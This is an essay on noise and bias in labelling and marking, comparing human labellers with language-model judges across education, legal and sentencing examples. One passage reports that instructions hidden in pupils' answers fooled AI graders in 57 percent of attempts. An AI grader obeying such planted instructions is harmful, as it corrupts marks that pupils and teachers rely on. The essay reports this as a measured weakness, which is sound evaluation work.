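Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025), in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, tested six models on transcripts of mathematics lessons. The models labelled what teachers said with one of six "talk moves", such as restating a pupil's idea or pressing for reasoning, or with "none". Human experts had already labelled the transcripts, and their kappa with one another was above 0.90. The models' kappa with the experts ran from 0.38 to 0.58. (*Modernizing Ground Truth* quotes this range for tutoring dialogues, but the transcripts are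 of school lessons.)

| Task | Model | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Talk moves in lessons | Gemini 2.5 Pro, definitions only | 0.38 |
| Talk moves in lessons | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the manual's examples | 0.57 |
| Talk moves in lessons | GPT-5, definitions only | 0.47 |
| Talk moves in lessons | GPT-5, with the manual's examples | 0.49 |
| Talk moves in lessons | Claude Opus 4.5, with the manual's examples | 0.58 |
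| Handwritten arithmetic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 |
| Mathematical drawings, from the image | Models of 2025 | 0.20 |
| Mathematical drawings, with a person's description | Models of 2025 | 0.47 |

All six models in the lesson study labelled too many moves. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, found about 75 percent of the moves the experts had marked, but nearly half of the moves it reported were ones the experts had not marked.

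Some of these extra moves may be real ones that the experts overlooked. The experts' high kappa with one another doesn't rule this out. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelled more than 10,000 texts for what they revealed about the speaker. When an expert re-examined the texts on which people and a model had disagreed, the labels people had applied were usually right, but people had often missed about half the cases, and the model had caught some of those.

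The lesson study used models from late 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (September 2026) reports a much higher kappa of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels of tutors' moves. But people produced the reference labels by confirming or replacing each of the model's own labels, which favours the model. The team had also refined the prompt on the same kind of material. Better models may explain part of the improvement over 0.58, but we can't tell how much from these two figures.

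*Seeing the Big Picture* (Henkel, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on marking handwritten work, including 288 arithmetic answers by middle-school pupils in Ghana. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 95 percent of the arithmetic answers correctly, compared with 77 to 84 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1.

Gemini read only 89 percent of the pupils' final answers correctly, but it marked about 95 percent correctly. A misread wrong answer usually still looks wrong, so misreading usually causes a marking error only when the answer was right. About half the answers were right, so an 11 percent misreading rate should lead to marking errors on about 5 percent of all answers, which is what happened.

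Random misreading therefore becomes a bias towards low marks, and pupils with untidy handwriting would probably lose marks on one worksheet after another. Henkel and colleagues write that the weaker models tended to accept wrong answers, but their published counts imply the opposite. They report that 51 percent of the answers were wrong, and the counts match that figure only if most of the errors were right answers marked wrong. Of all the answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly rejected 21 percent and wrongly accepted 2 percent.

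The 150 drawings were diagrams, such as number lines, that American elementary pupils drew as their answers. Models barely agreed with teachers when they saw only the image. The often-quoted agreement of 0.47 applies only when a person had first described the drawing in words, so it doesn't show that a model can mark the drawings unaided. It was about as high as the agreement between two people, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was deciding what a good drawing is.

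### People who see the machine's label first

Many projects ask a person to check the machine's labels. Checking should catch the machine's errors, but it can also spread them. *Modernizing Ground Truth* describes a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which people became less accurate when they saw a wrong label from a language model.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked machine-generated labels on tables of emissions data. Participants who had to supply the correct answer whenever they marked a label as wrong made fewer corrections and left more errors in place than those who only had to mark the label. Seeing accurate or inaccurate labels at the start made no difference to how people treated later ones. Participants with a lower opinion of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong labels.

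This kind of checking can turn noise into bias without making anyone less accurate. Suppose two people label 100 clips on their own, and each gets a random 10 wrong. They agree on about 82 clips and make the same mistake on about one. Now suppose both check labels from a machine that is wrong on 20 clips, and each accepts a random half of its errors and makes no others. Each person is still wrong on 10 clips, but they now agree on about 90 and are both wrong on about five. Kappa rises, but a second checker is less useful because they miss more of the first one's errors.

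The team behind *WhoSaidIt* therefore showed people the model's label only after they had recorded their own.

### Circular validation

In *circular validation*, one model checks another's output and the project treats their agreement as evidence that the output is correct. Suppose a model labels 100 pupils, marking the 30 quietly engaged ones as disengaged and getting the other 70 right. A second model that shares the mistake confirms all 100 labels. If the second model made random errors on 10 percent of pupils, it would disagree with about 27 of the 30 wrong labels and about seven of the 70 right ones. The check is useful only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text by similar methods often make the same ones.

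Rhodes measured this with the rules mentioned above. A reference model's agreement rose from 30 to 77 percent across groups of rules, but the share of rules that a fixed check could settle did not change. Anyone judging the rules by agreement would have trusted the last group much more, without good reason.

Using a model from a different company makes the check stronger, but it still relies on one language model to check another. *Interrupting the Loop* had Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, judge 140 of the passages again, and then compared the models' verdicts with those of human readers. The second model can expose a quirk of one model family, and comparison with human readers can also expose errors that both families share, unless the readers make the same errors.

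Asking a model to explain its labels is another possible check, but *Modernizing Ground Truth* warns that models can agree with people's scores while giving different reasons, particularly on ambiguous cases.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of whether a model can stand in for a human labeller (or annotator). High agreement with people isn't enough to decide this, because there is no obvious level at which it becomes good enough. The test instead compares the model with what another person would have achieved. It needs at least three people who label the same cases, usually 50 to 100 of them. With three teachers and 100 clips, it works like this:

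1. Leave out one teacher, say Ana. For each clip, work out how often Ana's label matches the other two teachers' labels, and how often the model's label does.
2. Count the clips on which the model matches them at least as well as Ana, and those on which Ana matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. Suppose Ana does better on 18 clips, the model does better on 12, and they tie on 70. The model's share is 82 percent and Ana's is 88.
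3. Subtract a margin from Ana's share, because a person's labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled labellers and 10 for crowd workers. With the expert margin, the model's 82 percent has to beat 68.
4. Run a statistical test of whether the model's lead could be luck. Here the probability of such a lead by luck is about 0.6 percent, so the model beats Ana.
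5. Repeat the comparison with each of the other teachers left out, and tighten the statistical standard to allow for having run three tests.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the teachers, which means two of the three.

The result depends heavily on the margin. With the 10-point margin for crowd workers, the same model would have to beat 78 percent, and its four-point lead could easily be luck, so it would fail to beat Ana. The larger margin for experts makes economic sense, but it also makes the test easiest to pass where the labels are likely to matter most.

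Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompt. Results varied even within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, for example, models could replace people in judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

Passing the test doesn't show that a model is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model by their measure always gives the human majority's label. If three teachers all call the 30 quietly engaged pupils disengaged, a model that copies them matches the others perfectly. A model that is right about every pupil does worse than each teacher on 30 of the 100 clips. That gap is larger than even the expert margin allows, so the model fails. The test can also make a model look better than it is if researchers compare it with careless labellers, so Calderon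 and colleagues ask researchers to report human agreement beside the result.

The test also requires the same people to label every case. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's and recalculates agreement. The model passes if it is statistically clear that the replacement doesn't increase disagreement by more than a tenth. For example, if people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by up to 0.04.

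Results reported in November 2026 cover 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. A model passed on a dataset if it could replace a human labeller. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, or 35 percent. With the best prompt for each pairing, they passed in 47 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of the 17 it attempted. The task mattered more than the model. All the models could replace a person in judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but with the standard prompt none could in judging persuasiveness, which is closer to marking an essay.

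One image dataset has known right answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. People's labels were 94 percent accurate on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that passing reflects accuracy when people's errors are mostly not shared. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the model and the people have in common.

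A model can also pass the test while missing a legitimate minority reading. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the labellers. When they ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, passed in every group. The other three failed in the Latinx group.

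The test result also means little where people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that labelled at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among the student graders at King's College London was below 0.1 on every quality except correctness, so a model could pass as their replacement without being able to judge those qualities.

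## Ways of reducing noise and what they do to bias

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call their remedies for noise *decision hygiene*. Washing your hands prevents infections even if you don't know which germs were on them, and these steps are meant to prevent unidentified errors in the same way. Kahneman told Nesterak that organisations can take them without considering specific biases. Some of the remedies also reduce bias, while others leave it unchanged or make it worse.

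### Several markers on a simpler scale

Averaging independent judgements reduces noise but not shared bias, and it takes more time. Exam boards in England usually pay for one marker per essay, who follows a detailed mark scheme. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, asked whether a board could afford several markers if each did less work. Under the usual scheme, a marker chooses a level for each of two qualities and then an exact mark within the level, which markers find slow and difficult. Under the "levels-only" scheme, markers choose only the levels.

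Experienced markers tried this in early 2021 on GCSE English essays. They also tried *comparative judgement*, in which markers choose the better of two scripts. Walland and Benton then correlated the results with the same pupils' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
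| Detailed scheme | 1 | 149 | 0.61–0.73 (earlier research) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels only | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Comparative judgement | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparative judgement | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Comparative judgement | 19 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Three markers using only levels took about as long as one marker using the detailed scheme, and their average predicted the other essay's mark better. The gain from the extra markers is about what you would expect if they only removed noise. A correlation with an outside measure rises with the square root of reliability, so raising reliability from 0.63 to 0.84 should raise the correlation from 0.62 to about 0.72. The observed correlation was 0.71.

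The correlation is weak evidence about bias, because markers used the same criteria for the other essay, and a shared taste for long words would raise a pupil's marks on both. The reliability figures come from different formulas, so they allow only a rough comparison of the methods.

### Training, examples and discussion

Training brings people's standards closer together, which reduces level noise and some pattern noise. King and colleagues have labellers rate small batches, compare their ratings with those of experienced coders, and discuss the differences, usually for two or three rounds. Afterwards some items still go to two labellers, and if agreement falls the team stops and retrains. King and colleagues don't report how much each step helps. The gains may be modest, since in teaching, Hardy's certified raters met every two weeks and were still very noisy. Training also passes on the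 trainer's mistakes, which is why the rules for certifying BROMP observers limit who may set a country's first standard.

A codebook with an example for each score gives labellers something concrete to compare a case with. King and colleagues also suggest cutting a scale of five or seven points to three or four when labellers can't tell neighbouring points apart. Both changes should reduce noise, but they can narrow what the labels measure. If every example of an engaged pupil shows someone talking, labellers will learn to look for talk. Merging the top two points of a scale removes disagreements about which one applies, but it also hides any real difference between the pupils at those points.

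According to Walland and Benton, exam boards' detailed descriptions of each level have improved the reliability of essay marking less than the boards hoped. Such descriptions may also encourage teachers to teach only what earns marks.

Training can reduce bias if labellers get feedback on cases with known answers. In the blood-cell experiment by Epping and colleagues, labellers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images, rather than a fifth, showed cancerous cells, but they also raised more false alarms.

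Epping and colleagues also corrected the bias after the labelling. They asked people for the probability that a cell was cancerous, averaged nine answers per image, and compared the averages with the truth on the feedback images. Where the average was between 29 and 43 percent, about three-quarters of the cells were cancerous. Adjusting the averages upwards to match the true rates reduced the share of cancerous cells missed from around 55 percent to about 9 percent, with false alarms at about 3 percent. Adding labellers without this correction had hardly changed the share of missed cells. The method needs known answers, which engagement projects don't have.

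Discussion is the riskiest way to get agreement. Suppose three labellers each have an independent 70 percent chance of being right about a clip. A majority vote will be right 78 percent of the time. If they discuss each clip first and all adopt the most confident person's view, and that person is no more accurate than the others, they will always agree but be right only 70 percent of the time.

Discussion can also bring out something that only one person noticed. Satopää and colleagues expected teamwork to spread useful information among their forecasters, but also to encourage conformity, which increases bias and noise. The teams did better than people working alone, but every member still recorded a separate forecast. A labelling team can copy this by having everyone label alone, discuss the disputed clips, then label them again alone. If researchers keep both sets of labels, they can check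 which better predicts an outside measure, such as a later test.

### Parts before the whole, and what to see when

Kahneman's favourite decision hygiene method comes from research on job interviews. The interviewer rates each trait separately, sticks to facts as far as possible, and forms an overall view only at the end. Kahneman described this to Nesterak as delaying intuition without eliminating it. Someone labelling pupils' engagement could record where a pupil is looking, what they are saying and what is on their screen before rating their engagement.

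Rating each aspect of a piece of work separately reduces noise, as using several judges does, because independent errors partly cancel. The benefit shrinks when an overall impression influences every rating (the *halo effect*). A marker who likes an essay's opening may overrate its structure, evidence and spelling. Exam boards stop an impression of one answer from affecting the marks for another by sending each question to a different examiner, but a single marker usually gives all the marks for one essay.

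The halo effect depends on order because an early impression influences later judgements. Irrelevant information also influences judgements. In the experiments that Malouff and Thorsteinsson combined, it shifted marks by about a third of a standard deviation, so marking without names should remove the part of that effect that depends on names. Some forensic laboratories make examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before they see the suspect's. A labelling project can similarly hide the machine's label until the person has chosen one.

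Hiding information reduces bias if the information pushes judges the same way, and noise if it pushes them in different directions. But some context is relevant, and a marker who doesn't know that a child began learning English a year ago may misread what the child's essay shows. Shuffling the order of scripts or clips is easier and safer, but it only turns a consistent disadvantage, such as the one students late in the alphabet may face when scripts are marked alphabetically, into noise.

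### Comparative judgement

In comparative judgement, a harsh marker and a lenient one will make the same choice as long as they agree about which script is better. The method therefore removes level noise entirely. Pattern noise remains, because one judge may care more about ideas and another about spelling, so each script has to go to many judges. The usual way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that script A beats script B depends only on the difference between their scores, $a$ and $b$:

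$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If two pieces of work have equal scores, a judge has a 50 percent chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the higher-scoring piece is 73 percent with a gap of one point and 88 percent with a gap of two. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices. These scores are relative, so someone still has to decide what score is needed to pass.

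*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing between pairs of answers with marking against a rubric. An AI model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged them. On any given task, a lawyer either scored the answers against an expert's rubric or chose between two answers at a time. The lawyers' choices favoured the better answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for their rubric scores, where 50 percent is chance. A choice typically took 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7.

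Much of that advantage may come from length, since the better answers were usually longer. When the researchers rewrote the weaker answers to reverse the difference in length, they estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance. If length has nothing to do with quality, that leaves roughly 6 of the 17 points above chance. That is not far from the rubric's 4, though length may have helped the rubric scores too. But a good legal answer may need to be long. If it doesn't, comparative judgement made the lawyers faster and more consistent partly by letting them share a bias towards longer answers.

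Researchers have also disputed the reliability figures that made the method popular. The usual figure, *scale separation reliability*, is the share of the variance in scores that remains after subtracting an estimate of their error. Many projects used *adaptive* pairing, in which the software matches scripts with similar scores so far, to get more information from each choice. Adaptive pairing can exaggerate reliability. A script that wins its early comparisons by luck next meets other winners, and beating one of those raises its score further. Luck therefore spreads the scores apart, and the formula counts the spread as real differences in quality.

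Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested this on English essays. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, so noise made up 3 percent of the variance in the first case and 18 percent in the second. A separate non-adaptive study had a reliability of 0.70, but its scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

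Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education. Besides scale separation reliability, they calculated a more transparent measure by splitting the judges into two random groups, scoring the scripts separately from each group's choices, and correlating the two sets of scores. The median was 0.79, against 0.91 for scale separation reliability. Most of that gap arises because each group provides only half the data, and the standard correction raises 0.79 to about 0.88. They conclude that scale separation reliability is a fair guide to agreement between groups of judges if researchers require at least 0.8 instead of 0.7, and that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Neither measure can detect a preference that all the judges share, such as one for neat handwriting.

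The main drawback is time. In Walland and Benton's study, ten comparisons per essay took twice as long as one detailed mark and predicted the other essay no better than three levels-only marks, which took half the time.

### Comparative judgement with AI judges

Using AI judges saves most of the time people spend on comparative judgement. No More Marking, a British company that runs comparative judgement for schools, tried language models in 2025. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports that its founder, Chris Wheadon, and director of education, Daisy Christodoulou, found them a viable way to save time in many kinds of school assessment. The models had often disagreed with people when asked for a mark, but did much better when asked to choose the better of two scripts.

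No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes a later assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils in 177 secondary schools. Most schools let AI make 90 percent of the judgements. Teachers made 133,983 decisions, and the AI judges agreed with 83 percent of them. The company says teachers agree with one another about as often. Only 324 decisions involved a gap of more than 80 points on a scale from about 300 to 700.

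In the largest disagreement, the teacher had apparently marked down a good piece because the handwriting was hard to read. The company attributes all the very large disagreements to human error. But the scale that defines a large disagreement comes mostly from the AI judges' own decisions, so if they all shared a mistake, a teacher who judged the script correctly would appear to be wrong.

Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* reports 77 percent agreement in history, compared with about 85 percent in writing.

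No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) says the company had assessed nearly half a million pieces of writing by February 2026. It reports one clearly systematic error. The model that types out pupils' handwritten work sometimes improves it by adding sense that wasn't there. These corrections can help only pupils whose writing needs correcting, so they bias the assessment in favour of weaker writers. The company has a system for catching them. It also says that cheaper models let it have each piece judged many times, to weed out inconsistent and biased judgements. Repetition will deal with inconsistent judgements, but it removes only biases that vary from one judgement to the next.

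*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that AI judges comparing pairs of answers are consistently influenced by which answer comes first and by length. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the effect of position, but not a preference for longer answers.

Pupils may also try to manipulate an AI judge. *SoK* cites a study in which instructions hidden in an answer fooled AI graders using rubrics in 57 percent of attempts. In another study, planted phrases had less effect when the AI compared pairs of answers. No More Marking points out that, as a further safeguard, two teachers see every script even when people do only a tenth of the judging.

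### The US sentencing guidelines

Rules remove noise most directly, because everyone who applies the same rule to the same facts reaches the same answer. Kahneman's example of a simple rule that works very well is the Apgar score, in which doctors and midwives rate a newborn on a few signs and add up the points. It removes almost all the noise between doctors.

The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created a commission to write sentencing guidelines for US federal judges, and the guidelines took effect in 1987. A judge combined the seriousness of the crime with the offender's record to find a range of prison terms, and had to sentence within it except in unusual cases. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory.

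Because courthouses usually assign cases to judges at random, judges' average sentences should be about the same over many cases. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith used this in 1999 to measure the guidelines' effect. The difference between two typical judges' averages fell from 17 percent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to 11 percent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. Crystal Yang studied almost 400,000 defendants and reported in 2014 that differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise returned roughly to its old level, and that judges were happier.

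The timing of both changes is good evidence that binding rules reduced noise, but comparing judges' averages measures only level noise. A judge who is harsh on fraud and lenient on robbery can have an ordinary average. The 1981 study of 208 judges found that this kind of variation, called pattern noise, was larger than level noise for prison sentences. The comparisons therefore don't show how much the guidelines reduced pattern noise.

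The guidelines also left prosecutors with discretion. Yang found that they were more likely to bring charges with a mandatory minimum sentence before some judges than before others. A rule that binds one person can move some of the noise to whoever supplies the facts. A strict IQ threshold for gifted programmes does this when teachers still decide who takes the test.

The effect on bias is harder to judge, because there is no true value to compare sentences with. The figures from 1999 imply that the average sentence grew from about 29 months to about 35, and no measure of noise can show whether that was an improvement. Critics particularly objected to a ratio that the guidelines adopted from a 1986 law, which counted one gram of crack cocaine as much as 100 grams of powder cocaine. Most people sentenced for crack were Black, so even perfectly consistent judges would have produced a large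 racial disparity. Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010.

Rules also depend on the cooperation of the people who apply them. Kahneman warned that professionals who feel reduced to automatons will resist a rule and even sabotage it, and he thought nobody had yet found a way to persuade judges that more uniformity would help them.

### Algorithms and uniform error

Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues for letting an algorithm decide. A fixed algorithm gives the same answer to the same facts, so it has no noise. It may also have less bias, because it relies on statistical predictors where a person might rely on a mental shortcut.

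The standard example is bail, where a judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial. The Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) describes a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm outperformed judges. The strictest judges were also strict with lower-risk defendants. If they had been strict only with the riskiest, they could have prevented as much crime while jailing 48 percent as many people. The judges also tended to give too much weight to the present charge, a shared bias that the blog calls Current Offense Bias. An algorithm trained on what defendants later did, rather than on what judges decided, need not learn that bias.

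Sunstein accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs or the outcome they predict reflects it. Schools would face this problem if they trained an algorithm on past gifted nominations, because it would learn to pick the kinds of children teachers used to notice. Predicting later results in advanced classes would be better, but schools have those results only for the children they admitted to those classes.

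An algorithm's errors are uniform too. The University of Cambridge reports a 2026 test in which three AI models marked 761 undergraduate psychology essays. A bias in their marks made them least accurate at the boundaries between a first and an upper second and between a pass and a fail. Uniformity can also suppress a reasonable minority view. *SoK* describes a Thai bar exam question on which three examiners split over a point that the rules left open. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that fit or came close to the majority's reading, and none gave a score that fit the minority's.

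Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, object to uniform error on different grounds. They argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself, but becomes one when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, because all of them may then reject the same person for no good reason.

Suppose 1,000 qualified pupils each apply to five selective schools, and each school wrongly rejects 20 percent of them. If the schools have separate panels whose errors are independent, on average fewer than one pupil will be rejected by all five. If the schools share one algorithm, the same 200 pupils will be rejected by all five. Both systems make 1,000 wrong decisions. The algorithm would do better in a noise audit, but the separate panels are clearly better for the pupils, because almost all of them get at least one offer.

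Sunstein's argument is strongest for a single decision-maker that has to treat people alike, such as a court system or an exam board. Creel and Hellman's argument applies where people would otherwise get several independent chances, as in a school system that uses one engagement model in every classroom. A pupil the model misclassifies will be misjudged by every teacher who relies on it.

### Choosing how to spend a labelling budget

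Suppose a team has £3,000 to label 1,000 video clips for engagement on a scale from 1 to 5, and each label costs £1. In a pilot, several labellers independently rated the same clips, and the noise was 1 point. The team suspects that labellers rate quiet pupils, who appear in 30 percent of the clips, about 1 point too low.

It could pay for three labellers per clip, or pay for two and spend the remaining £1,000 on a better definition, by talking to pupils, adding examples of quiet concentration to the codebook and retraining the labellers. Suppose the new definition would halve the bias and leave the noise unchanged. The table gives the mean squared error of the average label, assuming labellers' noise is independent.

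| Clips | Three labellers, old definition | Two labellers, better definition |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet pupils | 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 |
| Other pupils | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| All clips | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The better definition gives a slightly lower overall error than three labellers and a much lower error for quiet pupils, but its labels for everyone else are slightly worse. If the suspected bias against quiet pupils is really less than about 0.86 points, three labellers give the lower overall error. They also do so if the new definition is harder to apply and raises the noise to 1.2 points, because its overall error then rises to 0.80, although its labels for quiet pupils are still more accurate.

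The team can test its suspicion before spending the money. Just after filming, it could ask 50 quiet pupils and 50 others how engaged they had been, then check whether the labels fall further below the pupils' own reports in the quiet group. If the gap between label and report has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the groups will have a standard error of 0.3. That is small enough to distinguish a bias of 1 point from none, but not from a bias of 0.7.

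In a close case, the choice should depend on how the labels will be used. If a school will use them to choose which pupils get help, errors about quiet pupils probably matter most, which favours the better definition. The case for the definition is stronger still if the labels will train a model, because random errors partly cancel over many similar clips but the model would learn the bias against quiet pupils. The team might then do best to collect one label per clip and spend £2,000 on the definition.
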